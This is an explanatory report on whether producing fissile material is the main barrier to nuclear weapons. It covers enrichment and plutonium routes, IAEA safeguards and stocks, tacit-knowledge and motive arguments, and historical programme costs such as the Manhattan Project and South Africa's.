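# Fissile Material Production as the Main Barrier to Nuclear Weapons

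## Fissile material and the steps to a nuclear weapon

Fissile material can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. In practice, this means highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium, and every nuclear weapon needs at least one of them. Neither occurs in nature in usable amounts, so a state that wants a weapon has to make the material in industrial plants or get it from someone who already has it.

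Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, put the combined inventory at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Nine is a low number eight decades after the first bomb, since many more states have competent physicists and engineers. One long-standing explanation is that fissile material is slow and expensive to produce, in plants that are hard to hide, and that this has held back more states than a lack of knowledge about how a weapon works.

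### Isotopes and the chain reaction

All atoms of an element have the same number of protons, but its isotopes have different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, where the number is the total of protons and neutrons in each atom. The two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions and differ in weight by little more than 1%.

When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Reactor operators keep this chain reaction steady, but in a weapon it grows exponentially. The National Academies' *Physics and Technology of Nuclear-Explosive Materials* defines nuclear-explosive material as any mixture that can support an exponentially growing chain reaction when enough of it is present in suitable purity and shape.

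Natural uranium cannot produce a nuclear explosion because more than 99% of its atoms are uranium-238. In its glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses "fissile" only for isotopes that neutrons of any energy can split, such as uranium-235. Uranium-238 splits only under fast neutrons, and far more often it slows neutrons down or absorbs them, so the chain reaction dies out. The US-Korea Institute (2011) likewise explains that natural uranium is mostly an isotope that cannot support the reaction an explosion needs.

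When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it turns, after two radioactive decays, into plutonium-239, which is fissile. Plutonium exists in nature only in traces, so practically all of the world's stock began as uranium-238 inside a reactor. Natural thorium yields fissile uranium-233 in a similar way. The IAEA counts uranium-233 as weapon-usable, but it has played almost no part in the world's arsenals.

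### Two routes from the same ore

The two ways to get fissile material from uranium ore are to concentrate the rare isotope and to convert the common one into another element.

- Uranium route: ore, conversion, enrichment, HEU.
- Plutonium route: ore, reactor, reprocessing, separated plutonium.

Both routes begin with a mine and a mill, which processes uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. On the uranium route, a chemical plant then turns the yellowcake into the compound that enrichment plants use, a step called conversion. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Because the isotopes are chemically the same, the plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass. Each pass separates them only slightly, so the plant repeats the process many times. Nearly all plants now use gas centrifuges, and the industry measures the effort of enrichment in separative work units.

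On the plutonium route, uranium goes into a reactor as fuel. Some reactors can run on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment. While the reactor runs, part of the uranium-238 becomes plutonium. Reprocessing then extracts the plutonium from the used fuel, which can be done chemically because plutonium and uranium are different elements. The difficulty is that the state needs both a reactor and a heavily shielded plant that can handle the intensely radioactive used fuel.

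Civilian nuclear power uses much of this equipment too. Most power reactors burn uranium enriched to no more than 5%, and a plant that makes such fuel uses the same basic process as one that makes material for bombs. In an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, Friederike Frieß and colleagues write that every state operating a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce weapon-usable material. Specialists call this capability nuclear latency. This is a broad use of "capability", because a state with a reactor but no reprocessing plant has plutonium only in used fuel.

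A state that has fissile material still has to design a weapon, make the nuclear and non-nuclear parts, check that they work together, and assemble them into something that an aircraft or missile can deliver. The Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001) describes these steps and rates the non-nuclear parts as less demanding than the fissile material, though still difficult.

### Grades and significant quantities

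The IAEA classifies uranium enriched above its natural level but below 20% uranium-235 as low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched uranium (HEU). It classes all HEU and almost all plutonium as "direct use" material, meaning that a state could make an explosive from it without enriching it further or irradiating it in a reactor. LEU and natural uranium are "indirect use" material.

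"Weapons-grade" is a narrower term for the material that weapon designers prefer. For uranium it means about 90% uranium-235, which keeps the mass of the explosive down. For plutonium it usually means about 93% or more plutonium-239, although the IPFM appendix sets the threshold at 90%. Weapons-grade plutonium gives off less heat and radiation than the reactor-grade plutonium in ordinary power-station fuel, whose usefulness for weapons is disputed. Uranium enriched to 60% is not weapons-grade, but it could still be used in a weapon. The same appendix cites studies which found that uranium enriched above 10% could serve in a practical weapon, though the IAEA and most national regulators have kept the threshold at 20%.

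The IAEA's unit for measuring nuclear material is the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount for which the agency cannot exclude the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for HEU. For LEU and natural uranium, which would need more processing, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. These figures allow for losses during processing. The IAEA warns in its glossary against confusing them with critical masses, as the Carnegie Endowment had done with the 8 kg and 25 kg figures.

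The uranium figure counts only uranium-235, so a stock given in kilograms of HEU must be converted to its uranium-235 content. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran held 408.6 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At most 245 kg of that was uranium-235, or just under ten significant quantities.

The agency plans its work using the unit and an estimate of how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal components for a weapon. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or HEU already in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds, one to three months for material still inside used fuel, and three to twelve months for LEU or natural uranium. These times determine how often inspectors must check the material. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a July letter that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of HEU within a month.

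The short times assume that all the necessary workshops exist, that the state has rehearsed with substitute metals, and that it has already built and tested the other parts. They therefore do not show that the remaining steps are easy once a state has the material. Inspectors have good reason to plan for the worst case, but it is poor evidence of how long real programmes took.

### The treaty and the inspectors

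The main international rules come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection, and in return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Every party agrees to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the treaty had 191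 parties and that its review conference had ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty places its controls on material. Article III requires inspection of all uranium, plutonium and thorium in a state's peaceful activities, and it forbids exports of such material, or of equipment specially made to produce it, unless the material comes under inspection. Article IV, by contrast, promises the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful purposes. The treaty therefore assumes that governments can track material and the plants that make it much better than they can contain knowledge.

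Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, install seals and cameras, and take environmental samples. In NPT member states without nuclear weapons, the standard agreement covers all nuclear material. An optional additional protocol gives inspectors more information and access so that they can also look for undeclared plants, which a state has hidden from the agency. The five nuclear-weapon states offer only some of their facilities for inspection. According to the IAEA (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025.

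*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes the purpose of safeguards as deterrence through timely detection. Inspectors cannot physically stop a state from diverting material, but they are meant to raise the alarm early enough for other governments to act. How much assurance safeguards provide varies greatly from state to state. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that for 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency could conclude for 75 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, its strongest finding. The agency could draw no conclusion about material at several Iranian facilities.

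### How much exists

The latest count, IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), estimates that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. These figures exclude material that has been through a reactor or is still in used fuel. The table combines this count with the national estimates in the appendix to Kristensen and Korda.

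| Holder | HEU, tonnes | In or available for weapons | Separated plutonium, tonnes | In or available for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 672 | 193 | 88 |
| United States | 476 | 361 | 87.8 | 38.4 |
| France | 29 | 25 | 105 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 22 | 120 | 3.2 |
| China | 14 | 14 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Pakistan | 6 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| India | 6 | none (naval fuel) | 12 | 0.7 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
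| North Korea | uncertain | uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| States without nuclear weapons | about 4 | none | 47 | none |

Several of these figures are rough. The estimate of Russia's HEU is uncertain by 120 tonnes either way, which is more than the combined HEU of all countries other than Russia and the United States. Outside estimates of North Korea's HEU range from 330 to 1,860 kg.

Close to nine-tenths of the HEU is in weapons or available for them, but about 430 of the 570 tonnes of plutonium are not, mostly because Britain, France, Russia and Japan separated plutonium from civilian fuel. International inspection covers little of the total. The IPFM counts 165 tonnes of plutonium under safeguards or monitoring, but only about 8 tonnes of HEU. Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues estimate that the combined stocks are enough for about 200,000 simple fission weapons.

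### Theft and purchase

With that much material in existence, a state or a group could in principle skip production. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* treats making and stealing as the two ways to complete the necessary step of obtaining fissile material. A terrorist group has no enrichment plant or reactor, so its only realistic option would be to steal or buy the material.

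According to the IPFM appendix, Israel may have illicitly acquired about 300 kg of weapons-grade HEU, or roughly eleven significant quantities, from the United States in or before 1965. The acquisition is unconfirmed, and Israel also built a reactor that analysts believe produces its plutonium.

The record since the Cold War is less alarming. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) counts 4,626 incidents of material outside regulatory control between 1993 and 2025, but only 14% involved nuclear material of any kind. Most seizures of potentially weapon-usable material involved grams, and a few involved kilograms, the last in 1994. These figures cover only what police caught, and nobody knows how many sales succeeded. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) reports weapon-usable material in more than 20 countries and describes gathering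 it at fewer sites as one of the most effective protections. The material barrier therefore depends on how well existing stocks are guarded.

### The claim

The difficulty of producing fissile material may have limited the number of nuclear-armed states more than a lack of knowledge about weapon design. Wood and colleagues call production the most difficult step in building a weapon, and the Carnegie Endowment calls obtaining the material "the major technical barrier". Carnegie notes that most states could manage an early type of design and that American college students have produced plausible designs from open literature. It adds that a reliable military weapon would still take a well-funded technical team, and that Iraq worked on the non-nuclear parts for several years before the 1991 Gulf War without success.

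The claim that fissile material is the main barrier does not imply that having the material is enough. Japan keeps 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium in the country, more than a thousand significant quantities, and has no nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 40 kg of plutonium and an unknown amount of HEU, and Kristensen and Korda think it has assembled around 60 warheads. Japan's restraint does not refute the claim, because the claim is only about states that try to build a weapon. Evidence against it would include states that wanted a weapon and had the material within reach but still failed, or a finding that most states without weapons have none because they never wanted them.

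## Whether know-how, organisation or motive matters more than material

Scholars have offered three other reasons why so few states have nuclear weapons. The skills needed to build a bomb may be hard to acquire, governments may manage weapons projects badly, or most states may never have wanted nuclear weapons. To the extent that these reasons explain the small number, the difficulty of producing fissile material is a less important barrier.

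### The Nth Country Experiment

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. American analysts called this the "Nth country problem", and in spring 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began an experiment to find out how far public knowledge would take such a country toward a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University, has published the files that the government has released.

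Livermore gave the job to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosive yield, meaning that a few such weapons would give a small nation more influence abroad. They could use the laboratory's computers for calculations but could read only open literature. A committee followed their progress and communicated with them only in writing, because facial expressions might have revealed whether they were on the right track.

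Livermore had planned for the work to take one year, but it took about three years part-time, or roughly three person-years. In April 1967 the team held a "hypothetical test" of the finished design. They learned the result only after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapon designer, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

The experiment, now nearly sixty years old, is good evidence that a small, able team could reach a credible design on paper from public sources. It is not evidence that the team could have built the device, because nobody built any part of it. The US government still withholds the design, the reading list and the main conclusions, so outsiders cannot check the verdict. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank thought not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American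 physics PhDs.

The files also include C. R. Henry's estimate of what the imaginary country would have had to spend. Henry called plutonium production "the major expense". A reactor and processing plants would have cost about $60 million, followed by some $10 million a year for uranium and the wages of several hundred people. Running the plants for a year would therefore have taken roughly a hundred times as much labour as the whole design. This comparison slightly understates the work on the design side, because the team assumed that the country had the laboratories and workshops to turn drawings into hardware.

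### Skill that blueprints leave out

American physicists had made a similar assumption in 1942. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought the only real difficulty was making the material. Wigner had badly underestimated the rest of the work. By 1945 Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000.

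In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, and the designers insisted that even their largest computer programs could not replace human judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if all weapons work stopped for about two generations, much of this skill would die with the people who had it. A later generation could still build a bomb, but it would have to reinvent a good deal of the craft even if it had the old documents.

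Those who stress know-how also point to states that tried to copy the bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although it had sent several scientists to Los Alamos. But the Soviet Union spent those four years building a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, so we can't tell from the delay whether skill or material held the project up.

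Programmes that already had their material provide better evidence. The historian Michael Aaron Dennis describes two in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. When the United States opened Livermore in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. According to press reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough HEU for two weapons in 1982, and Dennis thinks this barely sped up Pakistan's programme. Neither case is conclusive, because Livermore's designers were deliberately trying something new and the Pakistani story rests on the account of a scientist with his own interests. Both programmes also eventually succeeded. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure,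 but seldom stops it.

Another reply to the tacit-knowledge argument is that plants for making fissile material also require tacit knowledge. Dennis includes uranium enrichment and plutonium purification among the crafts that Americans had to learn by practice. He also describes how other laboratories often could not build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, until they hired someone who had worked with its inventor's group at Berkeley, even though the group had published many papers about it.

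Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had money, a large technical workforce, a thorough collection of open literature and much imported equipment, but its weapons programme progressed slowly. The 1995 article, as reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), attributes this chiefly to a shortage of skilled people, which held back both uranium separation and weapon design. By 1991 Iraq had neither enough material for one bomb nor a settled design. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore only partly a separate barrier, because it is also one reason the material is hard to produce.

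MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that control over fissile material had been the most prominent barrier up to when they wrote, and that producing it had typically cost far more, employed far more people and been far more visible than designing weapons. They add three cautions about their own thesis: everybody now knows that a bomb is possible, civilian nuclear power and conventional arms work teach many of the relevant skills, and a crude weapon might need less skill than the sophisticated ones states have aimed for. Their argument would matter most if fissile material came up for sale, because a buyer's only remaining problem would be turning it into a weapon.

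### How governments run their programmes

Later nuclear weapons programmes went more slowly than earlier ones, even though blueprints, trained engineers and industrial equipment all became easier to find after the 1960s. The political scientist Jacques Hymans tries to explain why in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). He counts seven states that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten other states that have launched projects since then, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have succeeded, after about seventeen years on average.

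If the starting date made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 160 times. The result depends on which countries count as having tried. Germany and Japan had atomic programmes during the Second World War, and if they are added as failures, seven of the nine early attempts succeeded and the probability of a chance result rises to about one in twenty. Leaving Germany out is defensible, because its government had decided against a full-scale effort by late 1941.

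Hymans blames politicised management. He argues that scientists and engineers do their best work when they have ample resources, control how they work and feel committed to the goal, usually out of national pride. States with strong, rule-bound institutions tend to leave them alone. In what he calls neo-patrimonial states, where power belongs to the ruler personally, leaders are more likely to meddle, threaten and play favourites, which harms the work.

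Hymans uses China as his example of success. Mao Zedong wanted the bomb badly, but General Nie Rongzhen shielded the scientists from political interference, and China tested a weapon in 1964, after about half a decade according to a review for the Carnegie Endowment (2013). His example of failure is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein always kept his scientists in fear. From 1987 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took control and imposed demands that Hymans describes as asphyxiating.

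Other specialists were not fully convinced. In a review symposium by McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, Gaurav Kampani points out that Saddam mostly left the scientists alone between 1981 and 1987, yet they made little progress. He puts more weight on the chief scientist's decisions, the lack of skilled staff and Iraq's weak industry. He also asks why the same regime managed to produce ballistic missiles and chemical weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union fits Hymans's description of a neo-patrimonial state and still ran the second-fastest programme in history. Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies which a gifted manager like Nie can overcome, and that Mao's circle was split between a faction that respected rules and one that did not.

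The index of government quality that Hymans used, which he calls very crude, allows a rough check. Fuhrmann lists ten weapon-seeking states with low scores, of which four (China, India, Pakistan and North Korea) succeeded. Of the other seven, all but South Korea succeeded. Moving the Soviet Union into the low group, as Fuhrmann's remark suggests, makes it five of eleven in that group and five of six in the other. Good government seems to help, but the pattern is weaker than the one by date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and tighter export controls also arrived around 1970. Hymans thinks his argument explains at least as much as they do, while Fuhrmann objects that the case studies never really compare the two explanations.

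Chase lists Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria as the failed projects, and none of the six is known to have produced enough fissile material of its own for a bomb. Hymans's evidence is therefore largely about which states manage to produce it. The task is still hard, since well-run programmes take seven years to complete it and badly run ones never do.

### Why states want the bomb

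Both arguments so far concern states that tried to build nuclear weapons, but most states never tried. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) sorts the possible motives into three models.

- Security: a state builds nuclear weapons when it faces a serious threat, above all a nuclear one, that it cannot meet in another way. A promise of protection from a nuclear-armed ally may be enough to make it hold back.
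- Domestic politics: the bomb serves particular groups at home, such as nuclear scientists, parts of the armed forces or politicians in need of votes. Foreign threats give these groups an opening.
- Norms: having nuclear weapons, or refusing them, shows what sort of modern state a country takes itself to be.

Most officials and scholars at the time took the security model for granted. South Africa fits the model well. The country built six weapons in the 1980s, when it feared Soviet and Cuban forces in the region, and destroyed them in 1991 after the threat had passed. Sagan warns, however, that such explanations are easy to construct afterwards. Leaders like to say that they acted in the national interest, and a historian who looks for a threat near the date of a decision will usually find one.

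India is Sagan's main counterexample. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. American intelligence had estimated in 1963 that India could test one by 1967 or 1968, but India did not do so until 1974. Sagan finds no crash programme between the two tests, only a long quarrel inside the government. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb partly because of estimates that it would cost $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, but he had left out the reactors and separation plants, which made up most of the cost of the material.

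Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test on the advice of a small circle of aides and scientists. Her defence minister heard about it ten days beforehand. Her government was deeply unpopular at the time, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admits that none of this proves what her motive was. Still, the test came six or seven years later than the American estimate, which suggests that politics held India back during those years more than any shortage of plutonium.

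Later work has partly restored the security model. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* compares several countries and finds that domestic politics and norms matter, but that security concerns shape both. Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that only very powerful states and weak states without a firm promise of protection have ever judged the bomb essential, which would exclude most states.

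Motive also makes it harder to say which projects failed. Chase lists Brazil as a failure, but the country's navy minister from 1979 to 1984 said that building a bomb there "would be stupid. We have no threats" (quoted in Debs and Monteiro, *Nuclear Politics*, 2016). If he spoke for the government, Brazil lost interest in a bomb rather than failing to build one, and its case is weak evidence that bad management or the difficulty of making the material causes projects to fail.

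### What the statistics can show

Political scientists have tried to answer this question by comparing many countries over many years. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) built a data set that distinguishes exploring the nuclear option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They used hazard models to estimate how likely a state is to take the next step in a given year. States were more likely to move towards a bomb if they had reached a certain level of economic development, faced military threats, lacked a great-power protector and had few ties to the world economy.

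In *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, Jo and Gartzke (2006) distinguish having a weapons programme from having weapons, and treat the first as a practical precondition for the second. In the accompanying article, security concerns and technological capability both help to predict which states start a programme. Security concerns, economic capacity and domestic politics help to predict which states acquire weapons. These findings count against explaining proliferation by means or motive alone.

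The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, and a common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten events for every variable in a model of this kind. Researchers at PNNL, an American government laboratory, also had too few cases when they tested a forecasting model against Singh and Way's categories. They had to add predictions for past years because so few states were in any stage of proliferation at one time.

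Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that wants a bomb will build reactors and enrichment plants to get one. A high level of nuclear technology may therefore be a sign of motive rather than an independent cause, in which case a simple comparison will overstate the importance of capability. A comparison can also understate it, because a government that knows it could never afford the plants may show no interest in a bomb, and researchers will then classify it as lacking a motive.

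The sharpest dispute is over foreign help. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of studies in 2014, report that security guarantees make allies less likely to seek their own weapons, while the IAEA's technical cooperation programme makes proliferation more likely. Fuhrmann also holds that peaceful nuclear assistance encourages weapons programmes, particularly in threatened states. Hymans cites statistical tests by Alexander Montgomery that point the other way for badly governed states, and argues that such states gain much less from foreign help. He thinks it even harmed Yugoslavia's programme, because foreign contacts gave the best scientists a way to leave. When Tito ordered a bomb after India's test, he no longer had the people to build it.

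Research on latency addresses more directly whether capability leads to a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that the link is weaker than most people assume. A civilian programme gives a state more technical capacity, but it also makes a secret weapons effort easier for others to notice and leaves the state with more to lose from sanctions, since its reactors depend on foreign fuel and equipment.

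### States that could build a bomb and have not

The number of latent nuclear states depends on how latency is defined. In 1996 Sagan counted 57 states that were running or building power or research reactors. He also cited an estimate that about thirty states had the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons in a crash effort. Eight states had nuclear weapons then, so even if the thirty included all eight, more than twenty could have built a bomb but had not.

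A stricter test is whether a state has built a plant that can enrich uranium. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Brazil, Argentina and Iran have all done so, and none of them has nuclear weapons. All six know how to produce the material, so other reasons must explain why they don't have weapons. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have American protection, Brazil and Argentina ended their rivalry, and Iran has faced sanctions and attack.

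### Three meanings of "main barrier"

Calling fissile material production the "main barrier" can mean that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material. That is true, but a weapon has other indispensable parts too, so it explains little about why some states have the bomb and others do not.

It can also mean that the material is the most expensive part of the job. The evidence for this is strong, and some of it comes from people with no wish to play down weapon design. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept it, Henry's figures for the imaginary Nth country support it, and producing the material took most of the Manhattan Project's money. Other steps can still cause delays, as Livermore's failed tests and perhaps Pakistan's slow progress show.

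The strongest version of the claim is that most states have no bomb because fissile material is too hard to make. This is wrong for the twenty or more states that were able to build a bomb in 1996. They lacked a strong enough reason to build one, or had good reasons not to, and Sagan concluded that governments should work on the demand for weapons as well as the supply of materials. The later spread of centrifuges has strengthened that case. For poorer states the question is open, because expense and motive are hard to separate. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, had already started a nuclear programme when he said in 1974 that a Pakistan satisfied with its conventional arms would not risk its economy by diverting "vast resources" to one.

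Among states that did try to build nuclear weapons, the material barrier explains much more. It did not stop Pakistan or North Korea, but it lengthened their programmes, and Iraq and Libya had still not overcome it when outsiders shut their programmes down. Such delays give other governments time to offer protection, apply pressure or attack, and they give the state itself time to change its mind.

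## What national production programmes cost and how large they were

The Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Brookings, a Washington research institute, breaks this down by site, using figures from the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

| Site or item | Purpose | Spending, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
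| Hanford | Plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials | Mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Weapon design | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | Reserve option for reactors | 27 | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for 84% of Manhattan Project spending. Adding raw materials and heavy water brings the share spent on fissile material to about 90%. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that 73% of all spending went on "plant", which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off costs, and 27% on operations.

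The total in modern money depends heavily on the price index. Brookings gives $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 report for the US Congress, *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives about $10 billion in 1992 dollars, although American consumer prices rose by only about 12% from 1992 to 1996. Wellerstein, using an index of production workers' wages, gets $30 billion in 2012 dollars.

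### People, power and output

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report examined in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Turnover was high. About a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left in an average month, and the project had made some 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, or roughly one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. This estimate is probably a little high because it counts people twice if they left and were rehired.

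Wellerstein cites records, found by the physicist Cameron Reed, that put Oak Ridge's electricity use at about 0.9% of US generation, a large share for one project. He thinks the figure often given in popular histories, one-seventh, is far too high.

Wellerstein (2025) also reconstructed the plants' output in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*. Oak Ridge had shipped its first significant quantity of HEU by late March 1945, and Hanford had made its first significant quantity of plutonium by about the end of May. Both routes took less than three years from August 1942, when the project's spending began. The plutonium figures are approximate because Wellerstein read them off a poor scan of a declassified graph.

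The supply of fissile material determined the timing of the bombings. Oak Ridge had not shipped enough uranium for the Hiroshima bomb until about 17 July 1945, three weeks before the bomb was used. The plants kept running after the war, and by the end of 1946 they had produced about 42 significant quantities of HEU and 34 of plutonium. Brookings divides the spending up to August 1945 by four bombs to get an average of $5 billion per bomb (in 1996 dollars). This average is a poor measure of what a bomb costs, because most of the money paid for factories that soon made material for dozens more.

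The United States built plants for three enrichment methods and for plutonium because it was in a hurry and nobody knew which would work. A state starting today knows that several methods work and can choose one, so it would not have to divide its budget in the same way. The 4% share for weapon design also does not show that design was easy, since budgets reflect buildings and wages more than difficulty. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone.

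### What a minimal programme would cost

The Office of Technology Assessment estimates that a small programme would cost much less. Its figure, adapted from a 1984 study by Stephen Meyer, is $120 million to $300 million in 1992 dollars for a uranium mine, a small reactor, a reprocessing plant and a first weapon. American consumer prices have somewhat more than doubled since 1992. The plants would make about one weapon's worth of plutonium a year. Building the reactor and reprocessing plant would take ten to twenty experienced engineers and several hundred other workers several years.

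In this estimate, material accounts for about four-fifths of the cost, and designing and making the first weapons for the rest. Design takes a much larger share than the 4% at Los Alamos because production involves only one small reactor and its supporting plants. The split is an assumption based on early British and French experience, so it isn't independent evidence that material dominates. C. R. Henry's 1960s figure of $60 million for the plants of the imaginary Nth country, roughly $260 million in 1992 dollars, provides some outside support for the total.

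The Office of Technology Assessment calls its estimate unrealistically low because it assumes that the state builds everything in the open. A secret, full-scale programme without expert help from abroad could cost 10 to 50 times as much as one that makes a bomb or two openly or with assistance.

Enrichment is harder to price. The same report suggests that a centrifuge plant making 300 kg of HEU a year would cost $100 million to $500 million, excluding research. A country that already knew how to make and run centrifuges might add capacity for another 30 kg a year for $2 million to $5 million, though secrecy could raise the cost substantially. A plant using the Manhattan Project's electromagnetic method would cost at least $200 million, even if it made only 15 kg a year.

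Commercial prices are a poor guide to the cost of a weapons programme. A new enrichment or reprocessing plant for the power industry costs billions of dollars in the mid-2020s, but it serves much larger demand. One large power reactor needs more than 100,000 separative work units a year, and commercial enrichment plants have capacities in the millions. A significant quantity of HEU takes fewer than 5,000, so a military plant can be hundreds of times smaller. Scaling a commercial price down in proportion underestimates the cost, because small plants can cost tens of times more per unit of material processed. A government that wants a bomb also doesn't have to compete on price as a commercial operator does.

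### South Africa

South Africa produced uranium largely as a by-product of other mining, and its government hoped to earn more by enriching it before export. In early 1969 the government decided to build a pilot enrichment plant. It gave up a plutonium-producing reactor design the same year, partly because the reactor was taking resources from enrichment, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS).

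South Africa's enrichment plant made its first HEU in 1978. A runaway chemical reaction in the process gas shut it down in August 1979, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Resources on South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. It had nonetheless made enough HEU for one device by the second half of 1979. By the time it closed in 1990, it had produced about 400 kg of uranium enriched above 80%, or at least twelve significant quantities.

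Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, calls the process energy-intensive and inefficient. The Office of Technology Assessment puts its electricity use at 4,000 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, at least twenty times that of a modern centrifuge. At the output ISIS assumes, about 10,000 units a year, the plant would have drawn about 5 megawatts on average. The electricity used per unit made the reactor fuel expensive, but the plant's total demand was small for a national grid.

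South Africa took nine or ten years to produce its first significant quantity, counting from the decision to build the plant. The decision to build weapons came later, and accounts disagree about when. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, American intelligence dated it to 1973 and former president F. W. de Klerk dated it to 1974. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* reports that Waldo Stumpf, who had run the Atomic Energy Corporation, dated it to 1977, while officials of Armscor, the state arms maker, dated it to October 1978. Counting from October 1978, South Africa needed about a year at most, but only because the plant already existed.

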